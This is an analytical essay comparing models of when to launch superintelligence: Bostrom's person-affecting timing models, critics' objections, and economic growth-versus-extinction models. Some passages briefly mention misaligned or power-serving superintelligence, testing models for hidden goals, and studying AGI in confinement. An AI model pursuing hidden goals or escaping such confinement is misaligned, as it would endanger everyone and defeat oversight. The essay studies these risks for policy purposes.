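| None | 50% | 100% | 700 years |
| 5 years | 30% | 88% | 875 years |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 910 years |
| 20 years | 6% | 61% | 813 years |
| 38 years | 0.9% | 39% | 561 years |
| Never launch | – | – | 40 years |

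In the impersonal model, with the same launch risk and rate of safety progress, the recommended wait was 38 years. The answers differ only because the background risk in that model was existential catastrophe, at 0.1% a year, while here it is ordinary death, at 2.5% a year. For people alive today, waiting 38 years would be worse than launching immediately with a launch risk of 50%.

Rerunning the model later would not keep postponing the launch, a possibility one reader raised, as long as safety research keeps its pace. If the model gives an optimal wait of three years, and people run it again a year later for whoever is then alive, it will give a wait of two more years, because the threshold stays at 19% while the risk keeps falling towards it.

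#### Why very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch

The best wait depends on the rate of safety progress in a way that may seem odd. The table below gives Bostrom's results in years, with one exception. For a launch risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, he prints 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31, so the table uses that figure.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk starts at 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
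|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 14.3 | 31 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 15.5 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

If safety research achieves nothing, people die during the wait and the risk stays the same, so if launching is better than never launching, it is best to launch now. At a starting risk of 99%, it is best in the model never to launch. If risk falls by 1% a year, the first year of waiting takes it from 50% to 49.5%, which is too little to make up for the deaths that year. If risk falls by 90% a year, waiting is extremely valuable, but nearly all the risk is gone after two years. Long waits make sense only at rates between these two. With a starting risk of 50%, no rate of safety progress justifies waiting as long as ten years.

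The rows for slow progress should worry anyone who wants to use the model, because the optimal launch risk is higher when people are less able to reduce the danger. If launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the model is when the risk is still 32%.

#### How fast people really die

The model also overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes that 2.5% of humanity dies each year, which would be about 200 million deaths, more than three times the real number. Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years is reasonable as an average, but he spreads the deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die in old age, decades from now.

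Each year 62 million people die, about 0.8% of the population, and that share will rise as the people now alive grow older. If the death rate is 1% instead of 2.5%, the formula gives a best wait of about 17 years and a launch at 8% risk. Even on a strictly person-affecting view, then, a more realistic death rate nearly doubles the best wait in the main example.

### Patience, quality of life and caution

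The basic model values a year of life in the thirtieth century as much as next year. People often care less about things further in the future, and Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes a year of life 23 years from now count about half as much as one today.

Discounting future years greatly reduces the value of a very long life. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of about 33 years, while one of 40 years has a present value of about 18. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest risk worth taking therefore falls from 97% to 44%. The best wait in the main example changes much less, from 9.4 years to 11.3.

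Superintelligence might also make life better. If each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, the best wait at a 3% discount rate would fall from 11.3 years to 6.7. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, it would still be best to wait about three and a half years, because a better life afterward also makes it more important to survive the launch.

Quality of life can also reverse the effect of impatience. A higher discount rate lengthens the wait if life after the launch is no better than before, because distant centuries count for less. But if life becomes twice as good, impatient people want the good years to start sooner, and raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

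The third adjustment is for risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, even if winning also paid $10,000. Bostrom represents this with a standard economic formula in which extra years are worth less the more of them one already has. He sets the formula's parameter to a middle value from studies of how people value length of life, which makes a life 35 times as long about 14 times as good. This raises the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

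Every case in the next table starts at a launch risk of 50%. Each row after the first adds one assumption to those in the row above.

| Assumption | Wait if risk falls 10% a year | Risk at that launch | Wait if risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years | 19% | None |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% | 29 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | 25% | None |
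| Risk aversion | 8.4 years | 21% | 4.4 years |

Bostrom says adjustments of this kind do not overturn his basic result. That is fair when safety improves by 10% a year, since the recommended delay is always about 7 to 11 years. When safety improves by 1% a year, the recommendation switches between launching at once and waiting a generation, depending on assumptions that nobody can check. The risk-aversion figure is also less reliable than it looks, because nobody has ever had to choose between ordinary lives and lives of a thousand years.

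Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI and then pause briefly comes from a more elaborate version of the model, in which safety improves fastest once AGI exists and can be tested.

### Old and young, rich and poor

An average over all humanity hides a conflict of interest. In the main example, a person who expects to live ten more years should want a launch within about four months, at a risk of 48%, while someone who expects to live 60 more should want to wait about 13 years. Bostrom concludes that old, sick, poor and unhappy people should generally prefer an earlier date than people who are comfortable and secure.

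His averages understate the conflict. He assumes that after a successful launch, people would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. An earlier launch would not lower the death rate of people who are already that young and healthy, so if they cared only about length of life, they should want to wait until their own death rate begins to rise. Nearly all the deaths caused by a short delay would be among people who are older or less healthy.

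Policymakers sometimes follow a *prioritarian* principle, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier launch, because the worst-off have less to lose, more to gain and less time to wait. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger, because their life expectancy is lower.

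Much depends on what makes someone badly off. Bostrom considers four ways of bringing length of life into the judgement:

- If having few years left is a misfortune, old people deserve extra weight, and the launch should come sooner.
- If having lived few years so far is a misfortune, young people deserve extra weight, and the launch should come later. Bostrom rejects this view. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the younger child has the stronger claim.
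- If a short life in total is a misfortune, the result depends on the country. In rich countries, children can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress and so to outlive today's 80-year-olds, which favours an earlier launch. High infant mortality makes the result unclear in poor countries.
- If about 70 years make a full life and further years add little, young people have most to lose from a failed launch and old people have little to gain from a successful one. The best date would then be much later.

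Bostrom calls the last view the "full cup" and rejects it too. He suspects that extra years seem worthless after 70 because old age now brings illness, loneliness and pain, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value being alive, but it cannot show that the eighth century of a life would be worth as much as the second century.

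A weak point in Bostrom's prioritarian argument is that it identifies the worst-off by how people would fare without AGI. If we look at how lives would actually turn out, the worst-off might be children whom a failed launch killed at age five. Someone who gives priority to avoiding the shortest and worst lives could therefore use the same principle to argue for waiting.

People also care about each other. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, but her grandchildren might want an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

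### The future of humanity as something people care about

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom attacks Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today. He was shocked that Bostrom, who wrote *Astronomical Waste*, left out future generations. The paper postpones an impersonal analysis, and Haggstrom calls this a deniability clause because it lets Bostrom tell anyone who objects that the conclusions are reckless that he was only working out what one moral view implies, while other readers take the paper as an argument for speed.

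Bostrom answered in the online discussion that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. It might be one part of a more complicated moral view, and he thinks it is useful to study one part at a time. He pointed out that the paper's subtitle includes "existing people" and that his earlier papers had studied the impersonal view in the same way. He also admitted that people might well quote the paper carelessly.

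Working out what a single view implies is normal in philosophy, and careful readers won't mistake the result for a recommendation. But the paper sometimes goes further, as when it concludes without qualification that superintelligence should be compared to surgery rather than roulette. That holds only if one leaves out the people whom extinction would prevent from ever living.

Haggstrom's other objection would stand even if only existing people mattered. The model measures only how long and how pleasant their lives are, but people also want things that go beyond their own lives. Haggstrom suspects that an average person would refuse a 1,000-year life if it came with even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He is 58, and the model implies that someone his age should be less willing to wait for AGI than most people.

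Other critics said that the model omits wishes such as that one's children have happy lives, that the world does not end, and that one can understand the world one lives in. Bostrom replied that concern for children supports a later launch and concern for parents an earlier one. He added that most people already don't understand the technology around them, and that AI might explain it to them. He said that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the impersonal analysis he had set aside.

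That last reply is not convincing. If a woman of 70 wants humanity to continue after her death, someone who exists now has that wish. A model of what is good for existing people can leave her wish out only by assuming that nothing matters to them except their own experiences. That assumption is separate from the person-affecting view and much more doubtful.

How strongly people hold such wishes is uncertain. Bostrom thinks governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people, since they spend far more on present comforts than on preventing climate change and leave large debts to their successors. One defender of his approach added that birth rates are falling worldwide, and cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not treat human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest terms. A critic answered that caring less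 about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out as long as everyone alive is happy. The critic thought almost any politician would be horrified by a world in which nobody could have children.

Even mild concern for the future changes the answer substantially. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the main example, that would lengthen the delay before launch from 9.4 years to almost 20 and cut the launch risk from 19% to about 6%. The risk falls this much for a 10% sacrifice because average life expectancy changes slowly around the best date, while launch risk is still falling quickly. The person-affecting result is therefore a poor guide for anyone who also gives weight to future generations.

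Defenders of the approach say that longtermists have the opposite problem, because if 10²³ or more possible future people count equally, the eight billion alive now barely matter. One defender called any morality with that result "ghastly". He also argued that a government that forcibly prevents companies from developing a cure harms the patients who die without it, much as if it had held a gun to a surgeon's head. He conceded that his case for faster AI depends largely on the risk being low.

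One opponent of speed distinguished between harming people and failing to help them. A patient can sue the factory whose chemicals caused her cancer, but not the scientist who retired a year before he would have found the cure. This is a problem for supporters of speed because launching a system that may kill everyone looks more like what the factory did. Still, people who die during a pause lose just as much whether we call it harm or a failure to help, and an honest argument for delay has to count their deaths.

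### Long lives for everyone, or for a few

The life expectancy of 1,400 years looks arbitrary, but raising it would barely change the result in the main example. A life expectancy of a million years would shorten the best wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1, because at 1,400 years almost everything already depends on living to see a successful launch. Some readers suspected that the figure determined the result, and one complained that a million or a billion years would have made the model recommend launching at once in nearly every case, but the formula doesn't support this.

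A smaller gain in lifespan would make much more difference. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy to 100 years, the best wait would be about 14 years. If the increase were only to 60 years, the best wait would be nearly 20, and humanity should launch at a risk of about 6%. The model therefore depends on the assumption that superintelligence would largely defeat ageing soon after launch. If the treatments took decades to arrive, many of the people meant to benefit would die before receiving them.

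The model also assumes that everyone receives the treatments. Suppose only one person in ten does, and everyone else lives another 40 years as before. People would still live 176 more years on average after a successful launch. The model would then favour launching now over never launching, even with a 77% chance of killing everyone, although nine-tenths of humanity could gain nothing from it.

Averages can hide even worse trade-offs. In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the launch risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A critic pointed out that, under the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then exactly as bad as the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, since the survivors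 of the second could rebuild.

Bostrom replied that his later models account for some of what the simplest one leaves out, such as the declining value of extra years. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results were the same. And a lottery that gave everyone the same chance would still produce extremely unequal lives, which some egalitarians object to.

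These replies answer only part of the objection. Making the models more cautious changes the percentage, but the critic can restate the bargain at 19%, and killing a fifth of humanity so that the others can live for centuries is still appalling. The appeal to allowing progress is more convincing for a scientist whose discovery somebody else misuses than for a company that deliberately launches a system it believes has a 19% chance of killing everyone. The point about inequality is sound, but it gives no reason to prefer a gamble in which everyone may die.

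The model treats failure as death and nothing worse, which some readers thought too optimistic. A superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people might let them rule everyone else forever, and some of them might be cruel. A more hopeful reader answered that nobody would need human servants once machines did all work better than people. Someone replied that some rulers enjoy dominating people even when it isn't useful. If a failed launch were on average as bad for people as a successful one would be good, the best wait in the main example would rise from 9.4 years to about 16.

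### Medicine and brain preservation

Many of the people superintelligence might save could perhaps be saved in other ways. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that smarter-than-human AI could cure diseases far faster than humans can, and that delaying it would lead to more deaths if it were safe. But they expect a superintelligence built soon to kill sick and dying people along with everyone else, so they think these people have a better chance of surviving if humanity stops developing it.

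They propose three other ways to help:

- Ordinary medical research can continue without superintelligence, and they consider gene therapy and cancer vaccines especially promising.
- Narrow AI can speed up that research.
- Doctors could preserve the brains of people who die, in the hope that later medicine will revive them and restore their health. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI capable of making people immortal could almost certainly restore a well-preserved brain.

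They reject "now or never" as a false choice. That criticism applies to Bostrom's simplest model but not to his timing model, which compares every possible launch date. That model also shows how much their proposals would have to achieve. If better medicine halved the death rate, the best wait in the main example would rise from 9.4 years to about 15, and the launch risk would fall to 10%. If doctors preserved everybody who died and a successful superintelligence could revive half of them, the best wait would be about 17 years.

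Bostrom agrees that a medical breakthrough could justify a much longer wait, even before it arrives, as long as people expect it. Suppose they became confident that treatments available within five years would slow ageing by 90%. A 50-year wait would then carry the same risk of death for them as a wait of less than ten years does now.

Bostrom doubts that anti-ageing treatments will arrive quickly, because clinical trials take years and a new therapy needs longer still to reach most of the world. But he doesn't estimate how likely they are. A critic found the omission odd, because the paper works through eight scenarios for the pace of safety research and Bostrom says that effective anti-ageing medicine could greatly change the best date. When readers raised the point, he replied that progress on ageing has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

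The paper doesn't mention brain preservation, which several readers complained about. In the discussion, Bostrom said there was at least a fair chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough for later revival, and that this may have been true for decades. Yet hardly anyone signs up, and he thought one reason might be that people don't want to wake up cut off from the society they knew.

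Yudkowsky and Soares claim that preservation offers better odds than superintelligence, but they give no numbers, and the claim follows mainly from their belief that launching superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Nobody has revived a preserved human brain. A dying person could reasonably prefer an early launch to preservation if they put the launch risk at 10%, and preservation if they put it at 95%. Neither plan can help people who have already died without being preserved, so many people would still die for good during a delay unless preservation became routine.

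Better medicine also lengthens the best pause in Bostrom's more elaborate model, though less than one might expect. If AGI were available now with a launch risk of 50%, the best pause would be 1.3 years at a discount rate of 3%. If medicine cut the death rate to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause would be 6.3 years at the same discount rate, or 14.9 years at a rate of 1.5%. He argues that even if nobody died, people might want to launch within a reasonable time, provided that superintelligence would make life much better, safety kept improving and they preferred to have the better life sooner.

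## Growth against extinction risk in economic models

Bostrom assumes in his models that life after a launch would be better by some chosen amount, such as twice as good. Economists try to estimate the improvement from people's consumption, meaning the goods and services they use. An extra $10,000 a year transforms the life of a family living on $5,000, but makes little difference to a millionaire. So if AI mainly makes people richer, the richer they already are, the less reason they have to risk extinction, because each further gain is worth less than the one before and they would still lose everything if they went extinct.

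### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year while it runs, but has a constant chance each year of killing everyone. A planner chooses how many years to run it before switching it off for good. If humanity survives, people keep the level of consumption they have reached. To keep the mathematics simple, the model treats all the growth and danger as arriving at once.

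Jones chose 10% growth, five times the American average of the past 150 years, as a generous assumption about AI. He tries yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2%, both of which he calls "completely made up".

Running the AI for another year adds 10% to consumption but puts everyone's life at risk. The planner should therefore keep going until

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk.

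Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000, so the ratio on the left is now about 6. If the extinction risk is 1% a year, the ratio on the right is 10, and the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. If the risk is 2%, the ratio on the right is 5. People already value a year of life at more than five times their consumption, so the planner never runs the AI. The threshold between these two outcomes is a risk of about 1.7% a year.

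How long the AI runs depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this by a number called the curvature of utility. At a curvature of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, however rich people are. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3 it adds a quarter as much. With a yearly extinction risk of 1%, Jones gets these results:

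| Curvature | Years the AI runs | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

The middle row is easy to check by hand. At a curvature of 2, welfare per year is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. The constant 7 is set so that a year of life today is worth six years' consumption.

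1. Dividing welfare by the value of a proportional rise in consumption, which is 1/*c*, gives the value of a year of life: 7*c* − 1.
2. The planner stops when 7*c* − 1 = 10, so *c* = 11/7, or 1.57.
3. At 10% growth, consumption reaches that level when e^(0.1*T*) = 1.57, so *T* is 4.5 years.
4. The total extinction risk over 4.5 years is 1 − e^(−0.045), or about 4%.

With logarithmic utility, welfare and the value of a year of life are both 6 + ln *c*. The planner then waits 40 years, until ln *c* reaches 4.

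The results differ so much because welfare has a maximum when the curvature of utility is 2, but not when utility is logarithmic. At a curvature of 2, people today already have six-sevenths of the maximum, so even infinite wealth could make their lives only a sixth better. With logarithmic utility, enough growth can always make life twice as good again.

Even the logarithmic planner gains little from the gamble. A two-thirds chance of a welfare level of 10 gives an expected level of 6.7, compared with a certain 6 today, so accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction raises expected welfare by only 12%. Stopping after 20 years would give more than three-quarters of that improvement at a risk of 18%. The 40 years in the table are therefore the peak of a fairly flat curve, and a planner who was at all unsure of the numbers would have good reason to stop much earlier.

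How long people should want to run the AI also depends on how much they consume. At a curvature of 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, someone who consumes half the American average would want to run it for about 11 years, while someone who consumes twice the average would never want to start it.

### Why longer life changes the answer

In Jones's second model, the choice is between deploying AI permanently, with a one-off risk of extinction at launch, and never deploying it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest launch risk that would be worth taking.

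| Curvature | AI brings 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a curvature of 2, halving the death rate matters far more than making everyone infinitely rich, because extra years of life can be as good as earlier ones, while extra wealth adds much less than earlier wealth did. Jones's planner discounts the future by 2% a year, and half of that accounts for ordinary deaths. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more even if nobody gets any richer. A 75% chance of that future is worth as much as the original future for certain, so longer life alone justifies a launch risk of up to 25%. Bostrom's figure of 97% is higher mainly because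 he assumes that people would live about 35 times as long, not twice.

In the model, a planner who cares more about the future may tolerate less extinction risk or more, depending on whether AI also reduces the death rate. With infinite consumption and a curvature of 2, a lower discount rate reduces the highest tolerable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the highest tolerable risk from 30% to 91%.

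Anyone who takes the impersonal view should not see this as a reason to rush. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and a patient planner values that enormously. He also considers a simpler case where the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, and the limit is then 50%. Both figures also assume a choice between launching now and never launching, but a patient planner would lose very little by waiting for a safer launch.

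### Letting the planner wait

Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety work has reduced the risk. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Tom Houlden, 2024) adds the option of delay to Jones's model, along with ordinary economic growth of 2% a year while the AI is off.

Ordinary growth weakens the case for AI because people will get richer anyway. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, including ordinary growth shortens the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. With a utility curvature of 2, the optimal time falls from 4.5 years to zero if the planner discounts the future at 2–4% a year. Ordinary growth of 2% matters much less if the AI brings 30% growth, because it is then a poor substitute.

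Houlden next considers a six-month pause that reduces the yearly extinction risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI would bring 30% growth. In most of his cases the pause does slightly more harm than good, because it postpones the growth. It helps only if curvature is low and either the planner is patient or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%, while typical losses are around 0.4%.

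He also let the planner choose how long to pause, and at first found that pausing was seldom worthwhile. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, which had found the best option near its starting point instead of the best overall. With the error corrected, pausing is worthwhile in more cases, so the original finding is not a good argument against it.

Houlden's pauses also can't remove much danger, because the risk starts at only 1% a year. A pause can remove far more in Jones's second model if the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, as in the earlier examples. If the curvature is 2 and AI brings 10% growth but doesn't extend life, the best wait is about 41 years and the risk at launch is 0.7%. If AI would also halve the death rate, the best wait is about 22 years and the risk at launch is 5%. So a planner who cares mainly about wealth should be roughly as patient as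 one who takes the impersonal view. Wealth alone is a weak reason to hurry, and people who want AI soon have a much better argument if they expect it to extend life.

### Whether growth makes the world safer

Jones's planner can avoid extinction by leaving the AI off, but in reality the background risk would remain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that, because of this background risk, faster technological progress can reduce the total danger.

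In their first model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. If people moved through a dangerous stage twice as fast, they would face half the total risk from it, and if they stayed there forever, a catastrophe would be certain. Going back to the technology of 1924 might lower the risk for a while, but people would eventually have to live through the nuclear stand-offs of the twentieth century again.

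Speed helps in this model only if the time of perils eventually ends. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect that it will, based on the same diminishing value of consumption that makes Jones's planner cautious. When people are poor, they accept dangerous technology because they badly need what it produces. Once they are rich, extra consumption is worth little and their future is worth a lot, so they give up more consumption for safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety". The yearly risk rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar one economists have proposed for pollution.

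Long-run survival is possible in this model only if curvature is above 1. With logarithmic utility, which has a curvature of exactly 1, people spend more on safety as they get richer, but the yearly risk falls so slowly that a catastrophe is eventually certain. Someone who rejects Jones's one-in-three gamble because they think curvature is high therefore has a reason to welcome economic growth in general.

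Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the effect with a yearly risk that is 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of surviving is then about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would let people skip a decade of risk totaling about 1.1%, which would raise the chance of survival slightly, to about 65.7%. A launch risk of just over 1% from the technology that made the jump possible would cancel this gain.

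#### When faster growth doesn't help

The result assumes that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. If the danger from technology grows roughly with the square root of time, the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, the chance is zero. AI development looks more like this counterexample than like balanced growth when companies improve their models faster than researchers can learn to align them.

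Speed also doesn't help in the same way if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, and it falls only if some experiments are never done. If haste makes each experiment more dangerous, speed increases the total risk unless safety spending rises enough to compensate. In the 2024 model, spending often does rise enough, partly because one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this assumption fits some measures better than others. For example, monitoring sewage for new diseases protects everyone, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

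The 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concluded that concern for survival should typically lead people to speed up technology. The December 2025 version is a little more guarded about speed, stating that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that rate can be finite if danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. Growth above that rate would make humanity less safe, and nobody knows whether AI development is already past that point.

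A critic in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that speeding through the peak of the risk curve may not work if AGI makes the peak very high, and would prefer to flatten the curve by spending more on safety. If AGI brought a high risk every year, getting through that period quickly would still help. But if most of the danger lies in a single launch, the critic is right, because there is no risky period to shorten.

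The other weak point is the assumption that governments choose the right amount of safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an early version of the model, a commenter replied that countries may build dangerous weapons however rich they are, because they fear being conquered. This seems a more serious problem than the details of the curve, since a rich country can have as much reason to fear its rivals as a poor one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that bad enough policy could reverse their result. They also say the result is no argument against regulating risky technology, since growth makes people safer in their model largely by making regulation strict sooner.

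### Waiting to learn

Jones's planner knows the odds from the start, whereas the planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) learns about the danger over time. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, such as disinformation that damages democracy. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back.

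In their main example, there is a 20% chance that such a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. It would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. The planner therefore adopts the technology first in the sectors where misuse would do least harm, then in the others as a disaster looks less likely.

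If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, it takes about 40 years for every sector to adopt it. If the new technology grows by 3.8%, it takes almost 60. It seems odd that a better technology should spread more slowly, but Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons:

- A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth also makes a disaster worse.
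- If output will grow quickly for a very long time, most of the benefit lies far in the future, and a short delay loses little of it.

Under their formula, the first sectors adopt the faster-growing technology after about 9 years, compared with about 18 for the slower one. But the most dangerous sectors adopt it much later, which accounts for the delay. If a disaster would do less damage than the technology is worth, the result reverses and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

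This planner values every extra dollar equally, however rich people are, so the caution comes entirely from the chance that harm will be irreversible. The argument is therefore useful to someone who doubts Jones's assumptions about how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer.

The long delays depend partly on assumptions that favour waiting. Both technologies start equally good, so waiting sacrifices almost nothing at first, whereas current AI is already much better than older software at many tasks. The planner also learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable for many kinds of misuse, which people can recognise without widespread adoption. The assumption fits a misaligned superintelligence less well, because people would learn little about how it would behave from twenty quiet years without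 one. They suggest that if people learn about the dangers from early use, it may be better to experiment in a few sectors first.

Private companies would adopt the technology too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy Acemoglu and Lensman consider is to ban it from the most dangerous sectors until it looks safe enough. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that making companies liable for harm afterwards works better than restricting them in advance in many scenarios. That may well be true of disinformation or faulty medical advice, but it can't be true of extinction because no one would survive to sue.

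### What nobody has measured

These models mostly describe what a single planner should do for everyone, and they assume that welfare comes from consumption and staying alive. They leave out the value of self-government and most of the competition between countries. Like Bostrom's simplest model, Jones's models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and their view would make all his limits stricter.

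The best-measured inputs describe the present, such as economic growth of about 2% and a year of life worth about six times a year's consumption. The value of a year of life is estimated from how people value small risks of death, so it may not apply to a decision that risks human extinction.

Economists have estimated curvature too, but only from the choices of people with ordinary incomes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate. At that value, Jones's planner would run the AI for about eight years and accept a total risk of about 8%. Some people today are 55 times as rich as the average American, but nobody has lived in a society where everyone is that rich, so we have no direct evidence of how much people there would value more wealth.

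The evidence about AI itself is much thinner. Jones invented his extinction risks. Acemoglu and Lensman started from a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10%, then doubled that figure to cover lesser disasters. They took their growth figures from a consultancy forecast. No one has measured how much AI would lengthen lives, how fast a pause would reduce the danger, or how much building AI faster would increase it. Growiec (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calls for stronger safeguards to balance AI's economic benefits against irreversible harm, but the right amount to spend on them depends on the same unknowns.

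It is also unclear whether richer societies spend enough on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out regulation and work that also prevents smaller disasters. Even a hundred times that figure would have been little more than a dollar per person.

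## What extra time buys, and when it buys most

Some safety work takes time however much people spend on it, and every model of when to launch superintelligence depends on how fast that work goes. With a launch risk of 50%, the best modelled wait for people alive today was 9.4 years if the risk fell by 10% a year, but zero if it fell by 1% a year. The modellers chose these rates for illustration, and the real rate would depend on alignment research and testing. Extra time could also improve the future in ways that alignment doesn't cover, if institutions used it to adapt and people used it to decide what they want.

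### Work that more people can't speed up

Researchers can divide up some problems. If a hundred training methods might make a model more honest, a hundred teams can each try one. Other problems they have to solve in order. For example, they can't test a model for hidden goals until they know what a hidden goal looks like inside it. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work, and the longest chain of steps that depend on each other takes ten years. The work would take at least ten years whether a hundred people did it or ten thousand. A one-year pause would cover a tenth of the chain, while hiring more than a hundred people wouldn't finish it any sooner. AI systems doing the research could shorten the thinking in each step, but an experiment that has to run for a month would still take a month.

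Governments and courts also need time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to compress about a century of technological progress into less than a decade. To illustrate this, it describes the years since 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and an atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

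People would not speed up along with the technology. The paper compares this to living through the same century of change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In that time, people would have to decide what rights digital minds have, who owns resources beyond Earth, and how to control new weapons such as drone swarms. Aligned superintelligence could help with some of this later. But rivals are more likely to agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, so that agreement has to come before superintelligence.

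A short pause would help with some of these problems much more than others. A one-year pause during such a decade would give institutions eleven years instead of ten to absorb a century of change, which would barely help. But the same year could be very valuable if governments used it to make one decision, such as who may give orders to the first superintelligence.

Ord and MacAskill propose a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then put off anything irreversible, such as settling distant galaxies, until it had thought carefully about what kind of future would be best. On Ord's estimate of how fast galaxies pass out of reach, humanity would lose only one part in five million of the reachable universe by reflecting for a thousand years.

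This is a strong reason to delay irreversible decisions, but it may not be a reason to delay superintelligence. If people spent 300 years reflecting before launching superintelligence, a background risk of 0.1% a year would add up to a 26% chance of an existential catastrophe before the launch. If aligned superintelligence would make humanity safe, most of the reflection should come after the launch. People would need to settle beforehand only what the launch itself would determine, such as whose instructions the system follows and whether later generations can change them.

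### Hurrying first and pausing later

The basic timing models treat every year of safety work as equally productive. In his multiphase model, Bostrom assumes that safety work progresses fastest just after AGI is built. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems, and they don't know which design they will have to make safe. Once AGI exists, they can study the real system in confinement, look for failures as they slowly raise its abilities, and use it to help with their research. Bostrom calls this burst a "safety windfall". It fades as researchers run out of easy improvements.

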